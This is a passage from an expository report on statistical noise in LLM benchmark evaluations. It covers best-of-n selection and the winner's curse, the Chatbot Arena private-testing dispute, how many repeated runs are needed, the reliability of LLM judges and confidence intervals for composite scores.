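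If one system has an expected score of 3.6 and another has 3.4, the better system scores higher in only 58% of comparisons, ties in 14%, and scores lower in 28%. After rounding, it gets the higher grade in 38% of comparisons and the lower grade in 15%. These figures assume that the random variation in the two runs is independent. If both systems answer the same items, some of that variation is common to both, and a paired analysis can remove it.

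### Significance tests on two single runs

An evaluator with one run of each system can still test whether the difference between their scores is larger than the choice of items would explain. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

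Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared a method with itself to check what such a test can establish. They trained the same kind of neural network 100,000 times on each of seven language tasks, changing only the random numbers used in training. They split the networks into two groups and compared pairs across the groups. If the test measured differences between methods, the difference should have been significant in about 5% of pairs, but it was significant in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. On one task, a gap of about 2 points was typically enough for significance, but two networks trained the same way could differ by as much as 9 points.

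The test worked correctly. One trained network was better than the other, and would probably have been better on new items too. But another network trained by the same method might have been worse, and a test on the items from two single runs can't detect this.

The same problem arises in LLM evaluations when something affects every item in a run. The evaluator may generate a new rubric for each run, or a tool may be slow for an entire afternoon. Suppose the choice of items gives the difference between two systems a standard error of 1 point, and run-wide effects add a standard deviation of 1 point to each system's score. The true standard deviation of the difference is then √3, or about 1.7, points. If we test with a standard error of only 1 point, we will find a significant difference between identical systems 26% of the time.

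If chance instead affects each item separately, as when the system samples each answer independently, the spread of the item scores already includes that variation, so a test comparing one run of each system can be valid. But an evaluator can't tell from those two runs alone which situation applies.

### A lead that disappeared

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a single-run comparison of two configurations of a coding agent. One configuration led by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and by 0.300 on one task. If the score was a plain average over the five tasks that Jarmak later repeated, this task added 0.060 to the lead, so the leading configuration was slightly behind on the other four tasks combined.

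Jarmak then ran each configuration three times on the tasks. The lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task that had shown the gap of 0.300, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. The original lead came from an unusually low score by the other configuration.

These repeats used the same five tasks and automated tests. Jarmak averaged the three scores for each task, so the interval is based on only five differences, one per task. Jarmak draws no conclusion about other tasks.

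If the losing configuration failed this way in one run out of ten, three repeats would miss the failure 73% of the time. Such a failure would be a real weakness, but it would lower the expected score by only 0.006 (a tenth of 0.060). The original lead of 0.054 would still be far too large an estimate of the difference between the configurations.

### The best of several runs

With one run of each system, luck can favour either side. If an evaluator carries out several runs and reports the highest score, luck almost always raises the result. The chance that at least one of *n* independent runs earns a 4 or higher is

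1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance for a single run, 39% in the example. The highest of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of three runs averages 3.4 + 0.85 × 0.36, or 3.70.

| Number of runs | Average of the best composite | Chance that at least one run earns a 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 39% |
| 2 | 3.60 | 63% |
| 3 | 3.70 | 77% |
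| 5 | 3.82 | 92% |
| 10 | 3.95 | 99% |

The expected score is 3.4 in every row. Reporting the best run raises the score more when the evaluation is noisier. For example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the sub-scores, the best of three runs averages 3.92.

Reporting the best run also makes comparisons unfair. Suppose two developers have identical systems, and one reports the best of three runs while the other reports its only run. The developer with three runs gets the higher grade 47% of the time and the lower grade 9% of the time.

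### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

A fourth run of the same system has an expected score of 3.4, however high the best of the first three was. Ignoring ties, it has a 75% chance of scoring below that best run, because each of the four runs is equally likely to be the highest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because the result after an unusually high or low one tends to be closer to the average.

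A chance difference between runs can look like a real change. A developer who publishes the best run and tests again a month later may conclude that the system has got worse. A developer who rewrites the prompt after a bad run will usually see a higher score, even if the new prompt is no better.

When systems differ in quality, a high score is usually part skill and part luck. If both the expected scores and the noise follow bell curves, the best prediction of a system's expected score is

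average of all systems + (*V*/(*V* + σ²)) × (system's score − average of all systems)

where *V* is the variance of the systems' expected scores and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, half of a system's lead over the average is likely to be luck. A system that scores 4.0 when the average is 3.4 then has a predicted expected score of 3.7.

The winner's curse is the same effect in a competition. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. If ten systems each have an expected score of 3.4 and get one run, the winning score averages 3.95.

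Reimers and Gurevych also tested whether picking the best of many runs makes a comparison more reliable. They trained 50 networks for each side of a comparison and chose the one with the highest score on a separate validation set. The chosen networks still differed significantly on the test set in 9% to 29% of comparisons. Validation scores predicted test scores poorly, with rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.42.

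### Selection without dishonesty

An evaluator can select a lucky run without meaning to. If they do up to three runs but stop as soon as one scores 4 or higher, the chance of reporting a 4 or higher is 77%, the same as if they had completed all three and picked the best.

Repeating only the runs with disappointing scores has a similar effect. An evaluator may respond to a low score by looking for a software fault and trying again, but accept a high score without checking. If the evaluator repeats every run that scores below a 4 and reports the second result, whatever it is, the chance of reporting a 4 or higher rises from 39% to 63%, and the average reported composite rises to 3.54.

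Reporting the mean of all the runs doesn't fully solve this if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose the evaluator stops after one run if that run scores 4, and otherwise does a second run and averages the two. The reported score then averages 3.47, because a lucky first score is reported unchanged while an unlucky one is averaged with a second score.

Developers also select by score when they try many prompts or versions of a system and keep the best one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the effect of this selection in software in which an LLM writes four new versions of an instruction, tests them and keeps the winner. The researchers used separate items to estimate the winner's real gain, and found that the gain measured during selection was too high by about as much as a simple model of the noise predicted.

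Selecting the best version adds less bias when the versions' errors are positively correlated, because errors they share don't affect which one wins. If the correlation is *r*, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of three equally good versions would average 3.55 instead of 3.70.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate ratings on a scale like the Elo scale for programming contests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They could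 not see the private scores, so the counts show how many versions each company could choose from, but not how much choosing raised its published score.

To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, the AI company that made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

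The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that in March 2024 they had published their policy on testing unreleased models, and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. They also pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two scores that differ only by chance can publish the higher one.

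The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. In their summary, Singh and colleagues say that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but in their detailed account they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores vary. In its own simulation, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

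A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical versions. Under the Elo formula, a rating based on *n* votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points if there are no ties. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. The highest rating among 50 identical versions is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

Chance affects scores more when there are fewer votes. The confidence intervals for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B imply a standard error of about 11 points for each. If a company tested 27 identical versions with that much noise, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

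### Choosing a better model or a luckier score

LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the original simulation mixes two effects. If a company's versions differ in quality, testing helps it find a better one, which is a legitimate use of a benchmark. Only the part of the winning score due to luck is a bias, and it shrinks as new votes arrive.

The distinction is sound, so the 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger Aya model can't all count as bias. But the bias takes time to fade. Suppose a model's rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the site counts old and new votes equally. After 2,000 new votes, the rating would still be about 7 points too high on average, and after 3,000 it would be 5 or 6 points too high. Companies usually announce their results on the day of release, before new votes have corrected any of the bias.

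Choosing a truly better version can also mislead if the public gets a different one. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. More votes would have given a more precise rating of that version, but not of the model people could download.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The site still allows companies to test multiple private versions. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. A policy that Arena (2026) updated in April also requires companies to confirm in writing that the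 model they tested is identical to the one they will release. These rules address scores raised by luck and models switched between testing and release, but readers still don't learn how many versions a company tried.

### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many versions a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing, so they don't have to guess how many it did try. The answer depends on how similar the versions are. In their main scenarios, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

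They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by their average score on several tests. Of 394 comparisons between models ranked next to each other, only three passed an ordinary significance test, even assuming no selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. For most neighbours on this leaderboard, hidden selection hardly matters, because the lead is too small to support a conclusion even without it.

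Whether a larger lead is convincing can depend on how many versions a company tried before reporting the best one. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors. In Yang and Chen's basic calculation, this would remain convincing if the company had tried up to about 17 versions whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.56, but not if it had tried 27. On a later edition of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained convincing after every correction they made for 27 versions. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and there is no evidence that any company tried that many versions here.

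### The winner's curse on public leaderboards

A leaderboard can overstate the winner's score even if every developer submits only one version. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this overstatement on 14 benchmarks. They drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's actual size.

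The estimated excess ranged from 0.09 percentage points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 percentage points on a test with 50 tasks and 81 models. In general, halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks.

The researchers checked their method by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The gap between the winner's two scores, averaged across the benchmarks, was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

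On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used for their repeated runs, two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Such small increases are weak evidence of progress, but they may not have been luck, because the previous record holder's score was probably too high as well, which partly offsets the bias.

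These estimates cover only the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, not the luck of a particular run or the choice between several private runs, so the total excess could be larger. SWE-bench Verified also had problems unrelated to chance. OpenAI released it in 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) links the retirement to wider problems with coding benchmarks, such as incorrect answer keys and models that had seen the tasks in training.

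### When one run is enough

The main argument for single runs is cost. On SaaS-Bench, the benchmark of 106 office tasks, the three leading agents averaged 175 to 257 steps per task, so a single run takes roughly 19,000 to 27,000 steps. Three runs would cost about three times as much, and the evaluator might do more good by spending the extra money on new tasks or more systems.

Whether a single run can reliably rank two systems depends on the size of the gap between their scores. The three leading agents in Shi and colleagues' results scored 43.9, 43.8 and 43.2. If an agent's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 106 tasks has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the order of these three is close to random. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap of almost 10 points between the leader and the fifth agent, which scored 34.1. In the five-dimension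 example, if one system's expected score is one point lower than another's, it ties or wins in only about 4% of single-run comparisons.

Having many items also helps, as long as chance affects each item separately. If runs of 500 coding tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, within the range Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A lead of 10 points is then almost certainly real, but a lead of 2 could easily be chance. Jarmak notes that improvements of 2 to 3 points are common in comparisons of this kind, and warns against using a noise estimate from a different model or set of tasks.

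The defence also requires that the evaluator ran the system only once, or chose which run to publish before seeing the results. If scores on 500 tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the best of five runs averages 1.7 points above the expected score, which is nearly as large as many reported improvements.

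## What repeated runs can and cannot fix

An evaluator who worries that one run was lucky can choose a number of runs in advance, carry them all out and report the mean, which is less noisy than a single run. If a single run has a standard deviation of σ, the mean of *n* independent runs has a standard error of σ/√*n*, so halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

### How many runs a grade needs

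In the five-dimension example with independent sub-scores, σ is 0.36 and the expected score is 3.4, which rounds to 3. The margin in the table is 1.96 standard errors, half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean.

| Runs | Standard error of the mean | 95% margin | Chance that the mean reaches 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 19% |
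| 25 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2% |

Even after ten runs, the mean has about a 21% chance of reaching 3.5 and rounding to a 4. (A bell-curve approximation gives 19% because it includes only half of the cases where the mean is exactly 3.5.) It takes about 50 runs to bring the margin just under 0.1. If the sub-scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is three times as large and the same margin takes about 150 runs.

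The number of runs needed also depends on how far the expected score is from the cut point. To keep the chance of the wrong grade at about 2.5%, an evaluator needs (1.96σ/*d*)² runs, where *d* is that distance. This gives about 50 runs for a distance of 0.1, 200 for 0.05 and 1,200 for 0.02. If the expected score lies exactly on the cut point, no number of runs will settle the grade.

### How many runs a comparison needs

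The difference between two systems' means has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*) if each system gets *n* runs. A difference counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. An evaluator usually wants an 80% chance of finding a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For this, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

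runs per system = 2 × (2.80σ/difference)²

In the example, detecting a difference of 0.3 takes 23 runs of each system, detecting 0.2 takes about 50, and detecting 0.1 takes about 200.

Bjarnason and colleagues made the same calculation for coding agents. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Running two agents 36 times each on 500 tasks comes to 36,000 attempts, more than half the number in their entire study.

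### The same items or new ones

These calculations assume the evaluator keeps using the same items. But often the evaluator wants to know how the system would do on other items of the same kind, which NIST calls "generalized accuracy".

Suppose an evaluator draws *N* items at random from a large pool and runs the system *R* times on each. Some items are harder than others, so the system's expected score varies across items, with variance *b*². The score on each item also varies from run to run, and *w* is the average of this run-to-run variance across items.

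Averaging *R* runs on an item divides the variance within the item by *R* but doesn't change how hard the item is. The average for a randomly drawn item therefore has a variance of *b*² + *w*/*R*. The final score is the mean of *N* such averages, so

variance for new items = (*b*² + *w*/*R*)/*N*

If the evaluator cares only about these items, their difficulty is not a source of error, and the variance is *w*/(*NR*). This variance approaches zero as the number of runs grows, but the variance for new items never falls below *b*²/*N*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, show how to estimate variance components like these along with the difficulty of each item.

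How much repetition helps depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system solves half of its tasks on average. If it has a 50% chance on every task, *b*² is 0 and *w* is 0.25, so a second run reduces the standard error as much as adding an equal number of new tasks. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, *b*² is 0.25 and *w* is 0, so a second run gives the same result as the first. With one run, both cases give the same score on average and the same standard error for new tasks, so a second run is needed to tell them apart.

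### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both components. They ran each of 16 models five times with each of two prompts on each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They used LeetCode's own tests to check whether each of the 15,840 programs was correct.

For GPT-4.1, which solved about 60% of the problems, *b*² was 0.188 and *w* was 0.055 with the more detailed prompt. Putting these into the formulas gives the following standard errors, in percentage points.

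| Runs per problem | Standard error for new problems | Standard error for these 99 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 4.4 | 0 |

Unlimited repetition reduces the variance for new problems by a factor of at most 1 + *w*/*b*². Zhou and colleagues calculated this limit for 14 of the models, leaving out two whose settings were not comparable. At the median limit of 1.34, a confidence interval could shrink by at most 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. The largest possible reduction was 23%, for Gemini 3 Flash. The gains are small because, on average, 80% of the problems were ones that a model solved either in all five runs or in none.

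Zhou and colleagues then ranked all 16 models and tested whether each one was better than the next. For 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs, they could not tell at the 95% level which model would do better on new problems. The three pairs they could separate differed by about 7 to 8 points, and they could not separate any pair with a gap below 6 points.

GPT-4.1-mini, at 59.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 54.1%, are one of the unresolved pairs. If the question is only about these 99 problems, however, the fixed-problem formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference, so the 4.9-point lead is about three standard errors. GPT-4.1-mini was almost certainly better on these problems, but Gemini 2.5 Flash could easily have scored higher on another 99.

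### The best number of runs

If new problems cost nothing, an evaluator should run each problem once and spend the rest of the budget on more problems. But someone has to write and check new problems, and old ones may have appeared in the models' training data. Zhou and colleagues include this cost. Let *c*ₚ be the cost of adding a problem and *c*ᵣ the cost of one run on it. A budget then pays for *N* = budget/(*c*ₚ + *Rc*ᵣ) problems, and the variance for new problems is proportional to

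(*b*² + *w*/*R*)(*c*ₚ + *Rc*ᵣ)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on *R*: *b*²*c*ᵣ*R*, which grows with more runs, and *wc*ₚ/*R*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

best number of runs = √(*wc*ₚ/(*b*²*c*ᵣ))

In the LeetCode data, *w*/*b*² was about 0.28. The formula then gives 5.3 runs if a new problem costs 100 times as much as a run, and one run if it costs about 3.5 times as much. Because the number of runs must be whole, a second run is worth the money only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

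A wrong guess about costs widens the interval only slightly. Five runs are best at a cost ratio of about 88. If the true ratio is ten times higher, doing five runs instead of the ideal 16 widens the interval by only 1.3%. If it is ten times lower, five runs are too many and widen the interval by 9%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to measure *b*² and *w*, since one run per problem can't separate them. They recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs, then spending the remaining budget on new problems. The pilot's estimates are rough. With three runs on half of the problems, the estimated limit on the variance reduction was typically off by about 0.2, compared with a median limit of 1.34.

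They also state several limits. They set the temperature to 0.3. Higher temperatures are common in coding tests and would probably increase *w*. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also gain more from repetition. The problems were the most recent ones on the site, not a random sample, so "new problems of the same kind" is an idealisation. Real costs vary between problems and models. The results cover only short programs that automated tests can check, not agents that use tools or answers that an LLM judge scores.

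### Why noise between runs still matters

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend repeated runs because agents' scores vary so much. They measured variation on a fixed set of 500 tasks, where the error is *w*/(*NR*) and every extra run reduces it, so their recommendation does not contradict the 14% limit.

Their agents may also gain more from repetition on new tasks than Zhou and colleagues' models did. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 in one scaffold, so *b*² + *w* is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so *w* is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, and *b*² is also about 0.11. Unlimited repetition would then narrow the interval for new tasks by about 30%. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the true reduction could easily be nearer 20%.

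Repetition also helps more when the evaluator compares two systems on the same items. A hard item lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is

(*d*² + (*w* of system A + *w* of system B)/*R*)/*N*

where *d*² is the variance, across items, of the gap between the two systems' expected scores. If the systems find the same items hard, *d*² is much smaller than *b*², while the noise from both systems' runs remains.

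Zhou and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Gemini 3 Flash led QwQ-Plus by 8.3 points and stayed ahead in 98.9% of their resampled comparisons, which implies a standard error of about 3.6 points for the difference after five runs. From that standard error, *d*² is roughly 0.1 and the two models' values of *w* add up to 0.12. Running each model an unlimited number of times instead of once would narrow the interval for their difference by about a third, a larger reduction than for either model's own score.

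Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern across many pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, the variation in their answers from run to run usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, suppose an evaluator runs two typical models once each and ignores the fact that they answered the same questions. If their scores are near 50%, they must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to about 8 points, as does averaging many runs. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

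The main source of noise depends on temperature. In Wang's data for CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions added more noise than the variation in models' answers at a temperature of 0.2, but less at 0.8. Total noise was about the same at both temperatures. The result at 0.2 is consistent with the modest gains from repeated runs that Zhou and colleagues found at 0.3. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for scores from an LLM judge.

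### Asking the same judge again

Repeated scoring averages out a judge's random errors but not its bias. Suppose a bias towards long answers raises the example system's expected score from 3.4 to 3.7. The score from one run then has a 71% chance of rounding to 4 or higher, while the mean of ten runs has a 96% chance, so in this case repetition makes the wrong grade more likely.

Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, tested how far repeated scoring can improve a judge. For each of about 1,700 questions, GPT-5.4 rated four answers from 1 to 10, only one of which was correct. The answer with the highest mean rating counted as the judge's pick. The judge picked the correct answer 71.7% of the time with one rating per answer, 78.4% with three and 81.5% with eight. Eight ratings cost five times as much as one.

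Much of this gain comes from ties, which Lail counted as errors. Going from one rating per answer to eight reduced the number of tied questions from 353 to 77 and raised the number of correct choices by about 170. Breaking the ties at random would have achieved part of this improvement without extra ratings. Among questions without a tie, the judge was right about 90% of the time with one rating and 85% with eight, presumably because the questions that had been tied were harder.

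Repetition also made a cheaper judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agree more often with the full model, though most of the gain came by the fifth rating. The two chose the same winner for 65.1% of the questions when the mini model gave one rating, 77.5% when it gave five and 78.7% when it gave eight. Lail concludes that the models systematically disagree on about a fifth of the questions and that extra calls will not change this.

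In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges each compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times. A majority vote needed 11 repetitions on average to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. This figure helps estimate how many votes a stable verdict requires, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of the pairs.

### Judges that repeat one another's mistakes

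Using different judges removes some of the errors that a single judge makes every time, but only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether they do, using 84 verdicts in which the classifier Jev was confident but disagreed with the human label. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. For the other classifier, Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

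These figures probably overstate how often judges share mistakes in general, because they cover only the classifiers' most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess over independence was smaller, at 9 to 34 points depending on the test. Some of the errors may also not be real, since the human raters had disagreed for most of the 84 verdicts and the judges may have had good reason to reject the label. Still, the median of several judges' scores was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

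Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost of shared errors for a larger panel. Nine LLMs from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula that gives the equivalent number of independent sub-scores works for judges too:

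9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Kohli's nine judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones, and even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only as much as 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other judges provided as much as 3.5 independent ones. Agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right almost every time they all agreed.

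On the first set of questions, Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli needed the human labels to find out which judge was best. Without them, an evaluator might have picked GPT-4o-mini, which was right only 64% of the time on the first set, so the panel would have been the safer choice.

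### Runs, items or judges

The best way to spend a limited budget depends on which error is largest. The table shows which errors each option reduces when the evaluator wants to know how well a system would do on new items.

| Source of error | More runs on the same items | More items | Scoring the same answers again | More judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's answers vary | Yes | Yes | No | No |
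| The items happen to be easy or hard | No | Yes | No | No |
| The judge's scores vary at random | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One judge consistently favours a system | No | No | No | Yes |
| All the judges share a bias | No | No | No | No |

Adding items reduces every kind of variability that adding runs reduces, so it is usually the better choice if good items are available. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of agents that look up documents before they answer, compares three ways to divide the same budget among questions, runs and repeated readings of the retrieved evidence. The first uses 446 questions with two runs each and one reading; the second uses 298 questions with three runs and one reading; and the third uses 174 questions with two runs and five readings.

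The plans with 446 and 298 questions have almost the same total number of runs, so by the variance formula the one with more questions is better, unless all the questions are equally hard, in which case they tie. Assuming that readings of the same evidence vary independently, the plan with 174 questions beats the one with 446 only if the variance between those readings is more than about six times as large as *b*² + *w*/2. An evaluator who cares only about a fixed set of questions can't add new ones, so they have to choose between more runs and more readings.

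More items can't correct a judge that consistently favours one system over another. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with nine judges that scored 42 systems from 0 to 5. When an evaluator compares two systems on the same items, the error variance of each score is

*S*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ + *S*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ + *S*ᵢⱼ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + *E*/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

for *n*ᵢ items, *n*ⱼ judges and *n*ᵣ scorings of each answer. *S*ᵢ measures how much a system's relative performance differs between items, and *S*ⱼ how much it differs between judges. *S*ᵢⱼ covers differences specific to one item and one judge, and *E* is the judge's random noise. Only more judges reduce the *S*ⱼ term. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect was 0.63 points with 30 items and still 0.54 with all 80.

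Anand recommends adding judges before adding items, once there are a moderate number of items. The number of judges needed depends heavily on which ones are in the pool. With 30 items, MT-Bench needed 25 judges to reach a common standard of reliability when the pool included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, but only five when the pool was limited to the six current models. On Arena-Hard, one current judge was enough. The formula accounts only for differences between judges, so it leaves out the shared mistakes that Kohli found.

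An evaluator with several judges can rotate them, so that only one judge scores each answer. With three judges and a budget of six scores per item, all three could score the same two answers, or each could score two of six different answers. Every judge counts equally either way, so differences in strictness cancel, but rotation averages over six answers instead of two. *CyclicJudge* (2026) proves that rotation is at least as precise as having every judge score each answer or picking a judge at random, with the largest advantage when there are few scores. The proof counts only the cost of judging, so rotation is less attractive when answers are expensive to produce.

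Better instructions can cost less than any of these methods. Lail added a sentence to the prompt saying what mattered for each type of question, which raised accuracy with eight ratings from 81.5% to 83.6% at almost no extra cost. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale, and reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

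Having Anand's judges pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring them, removed nearly all of their disagreement about the systems. It also introduced a consistent error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. One repeat with the answers swapped would reveal this error, but no number of repeats in the same order would reveal it.

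## Confidence intervals for composite scores and grades

After several runs, an evaluator still has to estimate how far the mean composite might be from the expected score. Suppose five runs on the same items give composites of 3.6, 3.2, 3.4, 3.8 and 3.0, which are the values from the invented table at the start of this report in a different order. The first run alone rounds to a grade of 4, but the mean of all five is 3.4, which rounds to 3. A confidence interval shows how strongly the five runs support the grade of 3.

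### An interval from five runs

The five composites have a standard deviation of 0.316, and their mean has a standard error of 0.141. The multiplier of 1.96 in the previous section assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation exactly, but an estimate from five numbers is often too low. The t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, allows for this by using a larger multiplier, which is 2.776 for five runs:

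3.4 ± 2.776 × 0.141 = 3.4 ± 0.39

The interval runs from about 3.0 to 3.8. A multiplier of 1.96 would give 3.1 to 3.7, but intervals built that way from five runs contain the expected score only about 88% of the time. The correct multiplier falls from 12.7 for two runs to 4.30 for three and 2.26 for ten, so a fourth or fifth run narrows the interval a lot.

The interval contains the cut point of 3.5, so the data are consistent with either a 3 or a 4. If the expected score were exactly 3.5, the mean of five runs would fall at least this many standard errors below it 26% of the time.

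### What the interval does not mean

The confidence interval is for the mean score, not the score of the next run. A single run varies more than a mean of five, so the 95% range for a sixth run is wider, at 3.4 ± 2.776 × 0.316 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 2.4 to 4.4.

The 95% describes how often, over many repetitions, the method produces an interval that contains the expected score. It also isn't the probability that the expected score lies between 3.0 and 3.8. A Bayesian credible interval does give the probability that the expected score lies in a particular range, but it requires a prior, an assumption about which values were plausible before the test. With a neutral prior, the credible interval for these five runs is also 3.0 to 3.8. An evaluator whose prior reflects that similar systems usually score about 3.0 would get a different interval.

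Finally, the interval reflects only variation between the runs. All five used the same items and judge, so it does not account for the effect of item choice or the judge's bias.

### Clustering scores by item

Miller's 2024 paper was an early statement of these methods for language models. Miller observed that developers put the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead was significant, and recommended publishing a standard error with every score.

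It is easy to calculate a standard error that is too small by counting repeated answers to one item as if they came from different items. An evaluator who wants to know how a system would do on new items can avoid this in three steps:

1. For each item in each run, average the sub-scores.
2. Average the results for each item over the runs, which leaves one number per item.
3. Divide the standard deviation of these numbers by the square root of the number of items.

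Treating repeated answers to the same problem as independent can halve the standard error. In Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, doing so for GPT-4.1's 495 answers to 99 problems would give a standard error of 2.2 points for new problems instead of 4.5.

When items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, Miller uses a clustered standard error. The evaluator subtracts the overall mean from each item's score, adds up the differences within each group and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of items. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, their differences add up rather than cancel, which makes the standard error larger.

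On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. On MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points and the ordinary one was 0.86.

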